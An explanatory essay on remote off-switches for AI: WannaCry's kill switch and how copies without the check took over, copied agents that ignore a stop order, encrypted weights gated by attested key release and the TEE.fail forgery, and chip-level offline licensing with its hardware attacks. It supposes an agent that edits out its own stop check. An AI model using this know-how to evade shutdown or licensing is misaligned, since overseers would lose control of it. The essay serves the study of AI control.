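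Mackenzie could obtain only 2,725 of the files, but these accounted for 97.8% of detections. The check did not work in any of them. In about half, someone had changed the address or, more often, deleted it. In the rest, the program continued whether or not it connected. As with Suiche's sample, the changes looked like direct edits to the finished program, which suggests that the original authors did not make them.

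The archive was corrupt in all 2,725 files. Mackenzie ran a random selection that included the ten most common, and none encrypted any files or displayed a ransom note. The most common file, with 29% of detections, was the one Kaspersky had found on VirusTotal on May 14, 2017. The next two most common files contained the same corrupt archive and differed from the first only in how someone had disabled the check.

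Mackenzie and his colleague Andrew Brandt told SearchSecurity that most of the 12,481 files probably differed only in how the archive was corrupt (*Broken WannaCry variants continuing to spread*). A single changed byte makes a file count as new, so the total does not mean that thousands of people edited the worm. Brandt suspected that incomplete transfers between computers had caused the damage, though nobody had observed this. Hutchins argued that the people who had edited out the check had made clumsy changes that corrupted the program and disabled the ransomware.

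### Sixty million prevented attacks

Jamie Hankins, who had registered the original address with Hutchins, gave an estimate that seems to conflict with these findings. He said the switch prevented about 60 million "ransomware detonations" in June 2019 alone. Mackenzie quotes this as evidence that thousands of computers might still have the original worm. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there's an internet outage* reports that Hankins counted more than 17 million connections in one week in late 2018, from almost 640,000 internet addresses. Sophos saw the original file only 40 times in the same quarter.

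Part of the explanation is that Hankins was counting connections, and one vulnerable computer can make many. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry*, a review published in December 2017, had already recorded about 900 million. It explains that the total covers attempts and includes restarts and repeated infections. Sophos also sees only its own customers' computers, and the original worm may have survived mainly on networks without such protection.

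The edited copies may account for much of the rest. In about half of the files Mackenzie examined, the edits left the connection attempt in place but made the program ignore the result. These copies still contact the original address each time they start, and each connection looks like a prevented attack even though the copy keeps spreading. They could not have encrypted anything anyway, because their archive is corrupt. Neither Hankins nor Mackenzie estimates how many connections came from these copies, but 60 million is probably too high a count of prevented encryptions. Keeping the address online is still worthwhile, since one working copy of the original could start another outbreak.

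### How copies without the check took over

The switch stopped only the copies that responded to it, so the edited worms could keep spreading without outwitting it or having any goal of survival.

Suppose two strains of a worm can each reach 1.5 new computers per generation. A generation is the time it takes an active copy to spread to others. One strain has a check that halts it on 90% of the computers it reaches, and the other has no check. Each active copy of the first strain then produces 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 new active copies, and each copy of the second produces 1.5. Starting from one copy each, the tenth generation has:

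- 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 active copies of the strain without the check;
- 0.15¹⁰ ≈ 0.000000006 active copies of the strain with it, or practically none.

The strain without the check wins even if it starts out extremely rare. The next table starts with a million copies that have the check and one that does not.

| Generation | Active copies with the check | Active copies without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
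| 3 | 3,375 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 58 |

For the first seven generations, the switch appears to work very well, because the number of active copies falls from a million to about 19. The number then rises again, and almost none of the remaining copies have the check.

If each copy can reach *R* new computers and the check halts a fraction *h* of the new copies, the strain shrinks when *R*(1 − *h*) is less than 1. With *R* = 1.5, a check that halts just over a third of new copies makes that strain die out. Halting a larger fraction makes it die out faster but does not affect the other strain.

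These figures are averages, and a single edited copy might fail to spread. If the number of computers each copy reaches follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent chance events, the descendants of one edited copy eventually die out about 42% of the time. With five edited copies, the chance that all five lines die out is about 1%, so the owner can't rely on luck once even a few people have removed the check.

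The example leaves out the limited supply of vulnerable computers and the people who clean infected ones. Both probably helped the edited strains of WannaCry. The worm skips any computer that already has a copy, so an edited copy that arrived first kept the original out. People notice encrypted files and clean the machine, so copies that did no obvious damage were more likely to survive. If Hutchins is right that removing the check also broke the ransomware, the same edit made a copy harder to stop and to notice.

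By late 2018 the switch had been stopping unedited copies for more than a year, so nearly all the copies left to find were edited ones. Mackenzie's 2,725 files therefore don't show that most copies of a program will lose their check, and removing it may have been very rare.

### Copied AI agents

The same thing can happen to AI agents that never copy themselves, as long as people copy them. Suppose a software company sells an agent that runs with a local model, and 1,000 customers install it. The agent regularly checks for a stop order from the company and exits if it finds one. Five customers have removed this check because it kept causing crashes. When the company discovers a dangerous fault and issues the order, 995 agents stop, but a second order would stop none of the remaining five. If other customers then ask for a copy that still works, the copy they get will also lack the check.

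None of the five customers intended to defeat a safety measure, and the agent did nothing to protect itself. A check inside a copied program is vulnerable in this way whether it looks up a web address, reads a date or relies on a language model to obey a stop message. If an agent can deliberately edit its own code, the company can no longer count on removals of the check being rare or clumsy.

Most AI agents lack some of WannaCry's features. The worm was a file of under four megabytes that could run on almost any unpatched Windows computer. The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and need expensive hardware, so copies spread more slowly and can run on fewer computers. An agent's harness can be as small as the worm, but if it uses a hosted model, the provider can refuse its requests even after someone has removed every check from the harness.

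A developer could also avoid the failures caused by proxies and blocked addresses with a fail-closed heartbeat, although a customer could still delete the check.

Microsoft's patch worked against every strain of WannaCry because it fixed the flaw on the computers under attack and did not rely on anything in the worm. A computer infected before it was patched could still attack others, but it could not break into patched ones. Similarly, the bank in the earlier examples can protect itself against an unwanted agent by refusing the agent's credentials. This stops every copy from using the bank, including the five that ignore the company's stop order, but those five can still do whatever their own machines allow.

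## Encrypted model copies that need a remote key

In the last example, five customers kept their agents running because they could edit the program that contained the company's check. A developer can make its check much harder to bypass by encrypting the weights before sending them out. The customer then has the files but cannot run the model until the developer's server supplies a decryption key.

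A computer has to decrypt a model's weights to use them. Methods exist for calculating directly with encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes them as too immature for AI models. The developer therefore has to keep the decrypted weights in a part of the customer's machine that the customer cannot read.

### Protected memory

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or *enclave*, is a part of the hardware that isolates a program and its memory so that even the operating system cannot read them. It also disables debugging tools and can produce an attestation showing which program is running inside.

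Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents this technology as a defense against attackers who have broken into the servers. Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, also consider using it to place a model on a customer's premises without sharing the weights. They designed their system for secrecy, but a developer that can withhold the key can also prevent the model from starting.

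Large models run mainly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, so the protection has to cover the GPU as well as the main processor. Nvidia's GPU protection also requires a TEE in the main processor (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GPU releases the keys for a protected session only after the attestations from the GPU and the main processor both pass, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

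Accounts differ on whether Blackwell also encrypts the weights in the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that it does, but no cloud company then offered the chips in that mode for testing. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that the weights sit there unencrypted, protected only by access controls, because encryption would slow every calculation too much. Outsiders can't easily check, since Nvidia's system is proprietary and, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, difficult to inspect.

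### How the key reaches the model

The developer encrypts the model's weights *W* with a secret key *K* to produce a file, *C* = Enc(*K*, *W*). The developer can let the customer copy *C* freely because it is useless without *K*. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar design that encrypts the model's whole software package.

An ordinary program on the customer's machine starts the enclave, which contains a *loader* that will decrypt and run the model. The loader has no built-in secrets, because anyone could take it apart and find them. The hardware computes *m*, a digital fingerprint of the loader and the software beneath it. The loader creates a temporary private key, *s*, which never leaves the enclave, and a matching public key, *p*. The hardware then signs *m* and *p* together to produce the attestation.

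The developer's key server checks that the signature came from genuine hardware and that *m* is on its list of approved loaders. It should also check a nonce. If the checks pass, the server returns Enc(*p*, *K*), a copy of *K* that only *s* can decrypt. The customer's programs carry this message to the enclave but cannot read it. The loader recovers *K*, decrypts *C* and starts the model.

The developer has to keep the list of approved loaders up to date. If a loader turns out to have a security flaw, a customer could start that old version, obtain the key and exploit the flaw to read the weights. The developer can prevent this by removing the loader from the list, but honest customers who have not installed the replacement will also lose access at their next start.

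### Where the developer keeps the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key server. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who took over the developer's cloud account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. The developer can avoid this by running its own server, although building one securely is hard. It can also run the key server inside the enclave beside the model, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's recommendations for the most dangerous models effectively require this third option.

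A key kept inside the enclave is harder to steal, but the developer can no longer withhold it, because it is already on the customer's machine. To withdraw the model, the developer would need a separate permission that the loader has to renew. A developer that wants remote shutdown therefore has a reason to keep the key on its own server, even for models that need the strongest protection against theft.

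For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline until a model needs to start. This makes unauthorized requests less likely to succeed, but it would not work for a server that renews permissions every hour.

### Renewal and erasure

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the loader gets the key but do not describe renewal, expiry or forced erasure. Once the loader has the key, it doesn't need the server again until the machine restarts. If the developer decides to withdraw the model in January and the customer next restarts the machine in March, the model runs until March. WannaCry's startup check likewise couldn't stop copies that were already running.

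The developer has to add renewal and erasure to turn key release into a heartbeat. The loader sends a fresh attestation with a new nonce before its permission lapses, and the server replies with a signed extension. Setting the permission's length involves the same tradeoff between run-on time and outages as setting a certificate's lifetime.

The enclave can reach the server only through programs that the customer runs. If the customer blocks the exchange, the permission lapses. But the loader may also rely on the customer's machine for the time, so the customer could prolong the permission by setting the clock back. The loader could instead count the model's answers and stop after, say, 100,000. Restarting would not get around this limit, because the loader would have to request the key again.

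When permission lapses, the loader should overwrite both the key and the decrypted weights. If it only stopped answering, the weights would remain in memory, where a flaw found later might expose them. The encrypted file can stay on the disk. The developer cannot observe the erasure, so it must rely on the last attestation, which shows that the machine was running a loader programmed to erase the key and weights.

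The customer can control all the ordinary software on the machine and still be unable to interfere with the enclave. The arrangement fails if the customer can also forge attestations. The table covers only cases where the hardware and the loader have no other flaws.

| Step | What enforces it | Customer controls the software outside the enclave | Customer can forge attestations |
|---|---|---|---|
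| Weights stay encrypted in storage | Encryption | Holds | Holds only until the customer obtains the key |
| Hardware attests to the loader | A secret key in the processor | Holds | Fails |
| Server checks the attestation | The developer's server | Holds | Server accepts false evidence |
| Key and weights stay in protected memory | Processor and GPU | Holds | Fails, because the key goes to an unprotected program |
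| Loader requests renewal | The approved loader | Holds if the customer cannot alter its clock or counter | Fails, because the customer's program can ignore the deadline |
| Loader erases key and weights | The approved loader | Holds | Fails |

A different proposal, *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), would tie licensed weights to one device's hardware so that a copy would not work on another device. The developer would still need an expiry date or a renewal check to stop the model on the original device.

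### Gemini on customers' premises

Anthropic says it is researching and building confidential inference. Google already offers its Gemini models on customers' premises. In April 2025, Google Cloud announced a partnership with Nvidia to run them on Blackwell systems that customers could buy. The service has a connected version and an *air-gapped* version for sites with no link to outside networks. Sambi (2026), a Google vice president, says the air-gapped version is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies.

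Dell, which makes servers for the service, promises that models and data stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory. NVIDIA says model owners can protect against unauthorized access or tampering.

None of the sellers appears to promise that the model will stop when the license ends or that Google can withdraw it remotely. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises a "single, predictable per-server license", but this refers to the price. Google's contracts with customers may include terms on expiry and withdrawal, but a contractual duty to stop using a model does not technically prevent it from running.

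The closest thing to a shutdown mechanism is a response to tampering. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* reports that the model disappears from the appliance when the appliance turns off. If the appliance detects a violation of its protection, it also records a marker, and the customer has to return the appliance to a supplier. One executive said it "does time bomb itself if something goes wrong". Because this response depends on something being done to the appliance, it doesn't give a developer a way to withdraw a model from machines that nobody has touched.

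The appliance has to reconnect briefly, through a private channel, to receive a new version of Gemini. Google could use that connection to renew a license. But if the license did not expire, a customer satisfied with the old version could stay offline.

### What customers would object to

Many organizations pay for a local model because they do not want to depend on someone else's servers. Cirrascale, which also offers Gemini on premises, lists data-location rules, fast response times and regulatory compliance among its customers' reasons. If the model needs a remote key, their data can stay on site, but the developer can still stop their work.

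If a foreign hospital's local model needed a key from an American company, a US government order like the one that led to the suspension of Fable 5 could stop the model from working. The hospital might also lose the model in a commercial dispute or if the developer went bankrupt.

Accidental outages are another objection. A longer license would let the hospital keep working through a network fault, but a power cut would clear the key from memory. The hospital would then need to reach the key server to restart, even if its license had not expired.

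Customers and developers could share control of a model by using several key servers. Suppose three organizations, including the developer, each run one, and the loader needs renewals from any two. One server can then fail without stopping the model. But no single organization can stop the model or keep it running, so a developer that wants to withdraw it has to persuade one of the others to refuse renewal too.

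Air-gapped sites cannot renew their licenses online. An employee could carry requests and replies by hand, as in NXP's offline activation. With monthly trips, a model could run for up to a month after the developer withdrew it, and a missed trip could stop a model that nobody wanted to withdraw. Some secure sites would not let even a short request leave the building. The developer could give those sites twelve monthly licenses in advance, but could not then withhold any of them during the year.

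If a fully disconnected machine can restart without outside help, everything it needs to decrypt the weights must already be on site. The developer can still program the machine to stop on a fixed date, but cannot stop it earlier by withholding a key.

### Forged attestations

Attested key release is secure only if the customer cannot obtain the processor's attestation key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed that they had extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers that had Intel's trusted status. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, whereas earlier work had cited about $170,000 for a comparable setup. The attack required physical access to the server.

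The researchers worked with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected. On the AMD system, the researchers extracted secret signing keys from a protected virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature to prevent earlier attacks of this kind.

The attack also affected Nvidia's confidential computing because it relies on the main processor. With a forged Intel attestation, the researchers could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed the checks of two applications while running the work without any TEE protection. A key server that relied on the same evidence would send its key to an unprotected program, and the customer could then save the decrypted weights.

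Chuang and colleagues did not steal a commercial model, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. A design that encrypted the model key so that only a private key created inside the GPU could decrypt it might resist this trick, because another computer's attestation would not help the customer decrypt it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe such a design, in which only the GPU needs a TEE, but the Nvidia systems discussed here also need one in the main processor.

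Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise that their products will prevent physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. Intel told the researchers that it could not fix current processors by updating their built-in code. CyberInsider reported that Nvidia had acknowledged the findings.

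The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a cloud data center, where the operator guards the machines and the main threat is an intruder on the network. It offers little reassurance to a developer whose customer keeps the machine in its own building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require the organization hosting the machine to guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware's attestation key, but on the customer's premises that organization may be the customer.

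Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure location or accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places. A location check doesn't help when the approved location is the customer's own server room. A list of approved processors would stop outsiders from using keys taken from other machines, but the customer could still attack a processor on the list. Sealed hardware that reacts to tampering makes such an attack harder, but it is difficult to judge how much harder from the suppliers' descriptions.

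Most business customers will not try to defeat attestation, because they would risk a lawsuit and the loss of future models, and the work takes skill as well as equipment. Attestation is useful for holding ordinary customers to a license, but it is much weaker against a hostile government, or against a company that expects to lose access anyway and has little left to risk.

### One extracted copy

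If a customer extracts the unencrypted weights *W*, ordinary software can run any copy of them on any suitable machine without *K*. The developer can change its keys, refuse every renewal or switch off the key server, but these measures affect only customers who still use the encrypted version.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers not to use the same key for too many copies of a model. With separate keys, a stolen key opens only some of the encrypted files. Separate keys offer no such protection if someone extracts the weights, because every customer's file contains the same weights.

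Even a small risk at each site adds up. If each of *n* sites independently has a probability *p* of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten sites and 63% for a hundred. Over five years, a hundred such sites would almost certainly lose at least one copy. Real sites are not independent, because a flaw in one widely used processor can expose many of them at once. Their risks also differ, because some customers are far more trustworthy than others. A developer cannot undo a leak, but it can lower the risk by choosing its customers carefully.

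A customer whose access has ended can keep *C* and may be able to decrypt it later if someone steals the key or breaks the encryption. The developer can destroy its own copies of *K* to protect against a later theft from its server, but this doesn't protect against a break in the encryption.

A developer that publishes its weights cannot use this switch, because anyone can run the weights without a key. It can delete the download page, and its license can forbid certain uses, but neither disables copies people have already downloaded. Adding a program that checks for permission would not help, since people could load the same weights with a different program. However, anyone running a published or extracted copy still needs suitable chips, which can be designed to require a license to operate.

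## AI chips that stop without a license

A license check built into a chip applies to every program that runs on it, including one that loads extracted weights. Under *offline licensing*, an AI chip needs a signed license to run at full speed, and it stops or slows down once it has used up that license. The chip checks the license itself and never has to connect to the internet, because its owner can fetch a license on another computer and transfer it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these digital licenses from the export licenses that governments grant for shipping chips abroad.

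Researchers at the Center for a New American Security and at RAND proposed offline licensing for AI in 2024. In the RAND version, the license sets how much work the chip may do, a *meter* measures that work, and a *throttling action* limits the chip when the license runs out. The meter could count time, energy, arithmetic operations or data sent to memory. The throttling action could stop the chip completely or restrict one ability. For instance, slowing only the links between chips would make it harder to train a large model across thousands of chips but leave small jobs mostly unaffected.

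### Why an "off" message is not enough

If smugglers divert 10,000 chips to an unknown building, they can keep the chips off the internet and shield the building against radio signals. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) sees no reliable way to send those chips an "off" message and concludes that the switch has to be a dead-man switch. The smugglers then need a steady supply of licenses, so the regulator can disable the chips by withholding licenses, without finding the building.

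Until the regulator finds out that the chips are missing, a front company could keep applying for licenses as if they were still in its own data center. An earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), suggests surprise inspections to catch this.

### A license delivered by firmware

The 2024 paper describes the simplest version that might work on chips people already own. It would need only new firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip.

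When the chip starts, the firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for an unused license. If it finds none, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute. The owner sends the chip's identification number to the regulator, who decides whether this owner may use this chip and returns a small signed file. The file names the chip, gives the license a number and states how many clock cycles it allows. (A chip works in steps, and each step takes one or more cycles of its clock.)

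The firmware checks that the license file names this chip, that the license number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the cycle allowance is sensible, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. If all four checks pass, the chip permanently records the license number to prevent reuse and starts work. It subtracts cycles from the allowance as it runs, and when none are left, it halts and looks for another license.

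Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. Switching the chip off forfeits any unused cycles, because saving the count would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner cannot.

Owners could also stockpile licenses in case the regulator later stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator grant a chip more licenses only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

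### What the firmware version relies on

A license check in firmware works only if the chip won't run altered firmware. Many chips have *secure boot*, which checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before the chip starts. The chip also needs *rollback protection*, which blocks older firmware using a counter that can only increase. Without it, an owner could reinstall a version from before the license check, just as the railway staff in Dalian reinstalled an older version of Flash. Nvidia's documentation suggests that its H100 chip has both features.

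Recording used licenses is harder. The safest place for the record is in *eFuses*, tiny links that a chip can blow but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If it had 100 and used one per license, each license would have to last about 18 days for the chip to run for five years. The regulator's decision to stop a chip could then take 18 days to have any effect, or longer if the chip was sometimes idle. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to make a new request containing random data each time it starts. This removes the need for a record, but the chip then needs a reply from the regulator at every restart.

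Any one of several failures would defeat the scheme. Anyone with the regulator's private key could write licenses for every chip, and anyone with the manufacturer's could sign firmware without the license check. If the manufacturer signed even one release with a flawed check, owners who had that release could keep using it indefinitely. Someone with physical access might tamper with the meter or the halting mechanism. Petrie thinks these attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, but concedes that firmware alone cannot prevent them.

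The approach is attractive because it could be built quickly. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six months, while new hardware would take two to four years.

### Thousands of checks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design moves the license check from firmware into the chip's circuits and puts thousands of copies of it there. Each copy, called a *security block*, controls a small task the chip needs in order to work. A block might add numbers, or it might send data left or right based on the first digit of its address.

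Each block works on its own:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so it refuses to do its task.
2. It generates a random 128-bit nonce and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner, to the authorizer, the body that grants permission.
3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and, if it matches, adds a set amount to its allowance.
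5. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block stops again.

The circuits that carry these messages around the chip do not have to be trustworthy, because they could lose a license but not forge one. Stockpiling licenses is also harder than in the firmware version, because the owner cannot get a license for a nonce that the block has not yet generated.

The allowance counts operations, so it is hard to predict how long a chip will keep running after the authorizer stops renewing its license. Suppose the authorizer grants enough for two days of continuous work. A chip that works a tenth of the time would take 20 days to use it up, and an owner could leave a chip switched on but idle to save its allowance for an emergency. An authorizer who wanted every chip to stop by a certain date would need the block to measure time as well.

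Petrie estimates the cost in chip area from the number of transistors. The signature check dominates, with about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, or 36,000. Rounding up to 40,000 for the whole block gives

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. That is a share of transistors, so the share of area could differ somewhat, and it leaves out the wiring between the blocks and the rest of the chip. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of additional blocks could complicate the layout. Even if the true figure were several times higher, area would not be the main obstacle.

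The traffic is also modest. Petrie estimates that each chip would send about 10 kilobytes of nonces. At 16 bytes per nonce, that is consistent with a chip that has several hundred blocks, while a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. A data center with 10,000 of these larger chips would send 1.6 gigabytes each time it renewed its licenses, which is easy to send over a network and possible to carry on a memory stick. An isolated site may still object, because someone could disguise stolen data as random numbers and a guard inspecting the stick could not tell the difference.

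Petrie presents a design but reports no test chip, so nobody yet knows how well the blocks would resist an attacker with a laboratory and a supply of chips to practice on.

### The chance that an old license works again

If a block ever generated a nonce that some block had used before, an attacker who had kept the old license could use it again. Petrie puts the chance at about 10⁻²⁵, based on 36 × 10¹² earlier licenses. But the factors that the paper gives for that number are 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, and two licenses a day for five years, and they multiply to a tenth of it:

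10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹².

Dividing by the 2¹²⁸ possible nonces (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) gives roughly 10⁻²⁶. Petrie's printed total would be correct if each chip had 10,000 blocks, the number used in the area estimate, so the error may be in the number of blocks.

The difference doesn't matter in practice, because even an attacker who made a trillion attempts would have about one chance in a hundred trillion of a match. But both figures hold only if the nonces are truly random, and a faulty or sabotaged generator might repeat the same few numbers. Petrie therefore suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block, and giving some blocks a permanent counter instead of a random number generator.

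### Breaking the blocks

The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with about $1 billion and expert staff, which aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips without being noticed. It would be harder to defend against a government that has the chips, doesn't mind being noticed, and may have helped make them.

Such an attacker could try to make a block skip the signature check by disturbing it with a laser or a change in voltage, or could rewire the circuit with a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material on a very small scale. Both attacks are feasible against a single circuit. Petrie's defense relies on the attacker having to succeed thousands of times on each chip without damaging the working parts. Those parts sit right beside the security circuits and are too small for most ion-beam tools to resolve.

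If an attacker can bypass any one block 99.9% of the time, the chance of bypassing all 10,000 on a chip is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. On average, ten blocks would stay locked. It is less clear whether those ten would matter. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker has to bypass every block and in another that a majority would be enough. It depends on whether software could avoid the locked parts, so Petrie wants auditors to confirm that every path through the chip passes through several blocks.

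The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently. Ten thousand identical blocks share any design flaw, and an attacker who found a flaw might unlock them all the same way. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip, with different signature methods, including some that a quantum computer could not break.

One licensing scheme uses no cryptography. The authorizer and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each license must supply 50 that the block selects at random. After 100 monthly licenses, an eavesdropper might know half the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits each time. Petrie calculates that 2²⁵ guesses at one a second would take about a year. That holds if the block keeps requesting the same 50 bits. If it selected a new set after each wrong answer, the eavesdropper would have a 3/4 chance of getting each bit right and a (3/4)⁵⁰ chance of getting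 all 50, so a correct guess would take about 20 days on average. Limiting the number of wrong answers would fix this.

The main design has an advantage over the attested key release described in the previous section, which researchers broke by extracting a secret key from the processor. Petrie's main block contains only a public key, so there is no secret key to extract.

### Lost keys, stolen keys and broken connections

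Anyone who stole the authorizer's private key could sign unlimited licenses, and all the blocks would accept them. In the firmware version, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an update could replace it after a theft. In Petrie's blocks, the public key is built into the circuit, which protects it from tampering but also prevents anyone from changing it on chips already made. Using a different key for each batch of chips would limit the damage to that batch.

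If the authorizer lost every copy of the key, or an attacker destroyed them, the chips would use up their allowances and never work again. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy of the key to guard.

A broken connection is less serious. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a fallback. But a chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance, so it needs new permission to restart, as the hospital's encrypted model does.

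### Restrictions that chipmakers have sold

Chipmakers already restrict what customers can do with hardware they have bought. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a license to unlock certain functions of a processor. That shows that a chip can check a license in ordinary commercial use. But a customer who doesn't pay still has a working processor, and so has much less reason to attack the check than if the whole chip stopped.

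Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter is closer to throttling. In 2021, the company began restricting cryptocurrency mining on its gaming graphics cards. The limiter had to distinguish mining from other work. Petrie expects offline licensing to be simpler to build because the chip only has to compare a counter with zero. It should also be harder to evade because all work uses clock cycles, even if a user tries to disguise one kind of work as another.

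Both restrictions have the same weakness if the check is in software that the manufacturer supplies. Owners who dislike the restriction will look for a release without the check, so the manufacturer has to include it in every release that the hardware will accept. Building the check into the circuit removes that risk, but the manufacturer then can't correct a mistake in it.

O'Gara and colleagues think chipmakers may want such controls for their own purposes. Some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips and linked them for AI training, in breach of the company's terms.

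### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Both buyers and sellers worry about an off-switch that someone else controls. In mid-2025, China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely.

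Nvidia denied it that August. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argues against putting such controls in any chip, because hackers and hostile states would try to use them and a single fault or break-in could disable machines everywhere. Nvidia says its chips are in equipment such as hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. It accepts features such as remote wiping of a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls them. It compares a built-in kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

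The company cites the example of the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip for which the US government was to hold spare keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's keys undermined users' trust.

Some of this applies poorly to offline licensing. The designs are public, so the switch would not be a secret backdoor. A stolen licensing key would let unauthorized chips run but, unlike the Clipper keys, would not give access to what people had written. Regulators could also exempt scanners and game consoles. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

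The parking-brake comparison is fair, however, because the owner of a licensed chip depends on someone else's continuing approval. The objection about a single point of failure also still applies, because Petrie's thousands of blocks spread enforcement across the chip but all depend on the same authorizer. An attacker who disabled the authorizer's servers for longer than the licenses lasted could stop every chip that relied on them.

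A mistake could do the same. Mozilla could restore Firefox's add-ons with a software update, but a fault in a hardwired block might not be fixable that way. Petrie replies that chips already contain many third-party components whose failure would ruin the chip, and that designers know how to test for this. This is more reassuring about ordinary defects than about those that appear only when an attacker looks for them.

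### Sharing the power to sign

A single authorizer is most threatening to foreign buyers, because a government that could withhold licenses could shut down another country's data centers in a dispute. Both of Petrie's papers suggest requiring several independent authorities to sign each license. O'Gara and colleagues list how to design such a system as an open research question. They say it might be useful in agreements between rival states, each of which would want proof that the others were complying.

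If there are *n* authorities and a license needs *k* signatures, a thief must steal *k* keys to forge one. The chips stop when *n* − *k* + 1 authorities refuse to sign, and the system survives the loss of at most *n* − *k* keys. With five authorities, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that stop the chips | Keys that can be lost safely |
|---|---|---|---|
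| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring more signatures on a license makes forgery harder and an emergency stop easier, but it also gives each authority more power over everyone else's chips. Suppose only the United States and the buyer's government sign. If both signatures are necessary, the United States can still turn the chips off by itself. If either one is enough, the buyer is safe from a US shutdown, but the switch no longer restrains the buyer. Shared signing can't both protect a buyer from foreign shutdown and let a foreign government shut the buyer down. It is more useful when several countries all want a limit that none of them can lift alone.

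How well licensing has to resist attack also depends on the relationship with the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from the Center for a New American Security's proposal. At one end are owners who would spend little on an attack and fear discovery, such as most large companies. In the middle are owners who would spend heavily but want to keep the attack secret. At the other end are states that would spend heavily and don't care who finds out. Firmware might be enough for the first group, and Petrie's blocks are mainly for the second. Supporters of chip controls worry most about the third.

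### What Congress has asked for

The leading bill in Congress would help the government find diverted chips but would not give it a way to stop them from working. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspected prohibited users had them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

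A popular way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A server at a known place sends the message, and the chip signs its answer. Nothing travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. A slow answer proves little, since distance or a busy network could cause the delay. Using several servers can narrow the area. The method fails if the owner can copy the chip's signing key to a chip elsewhere.

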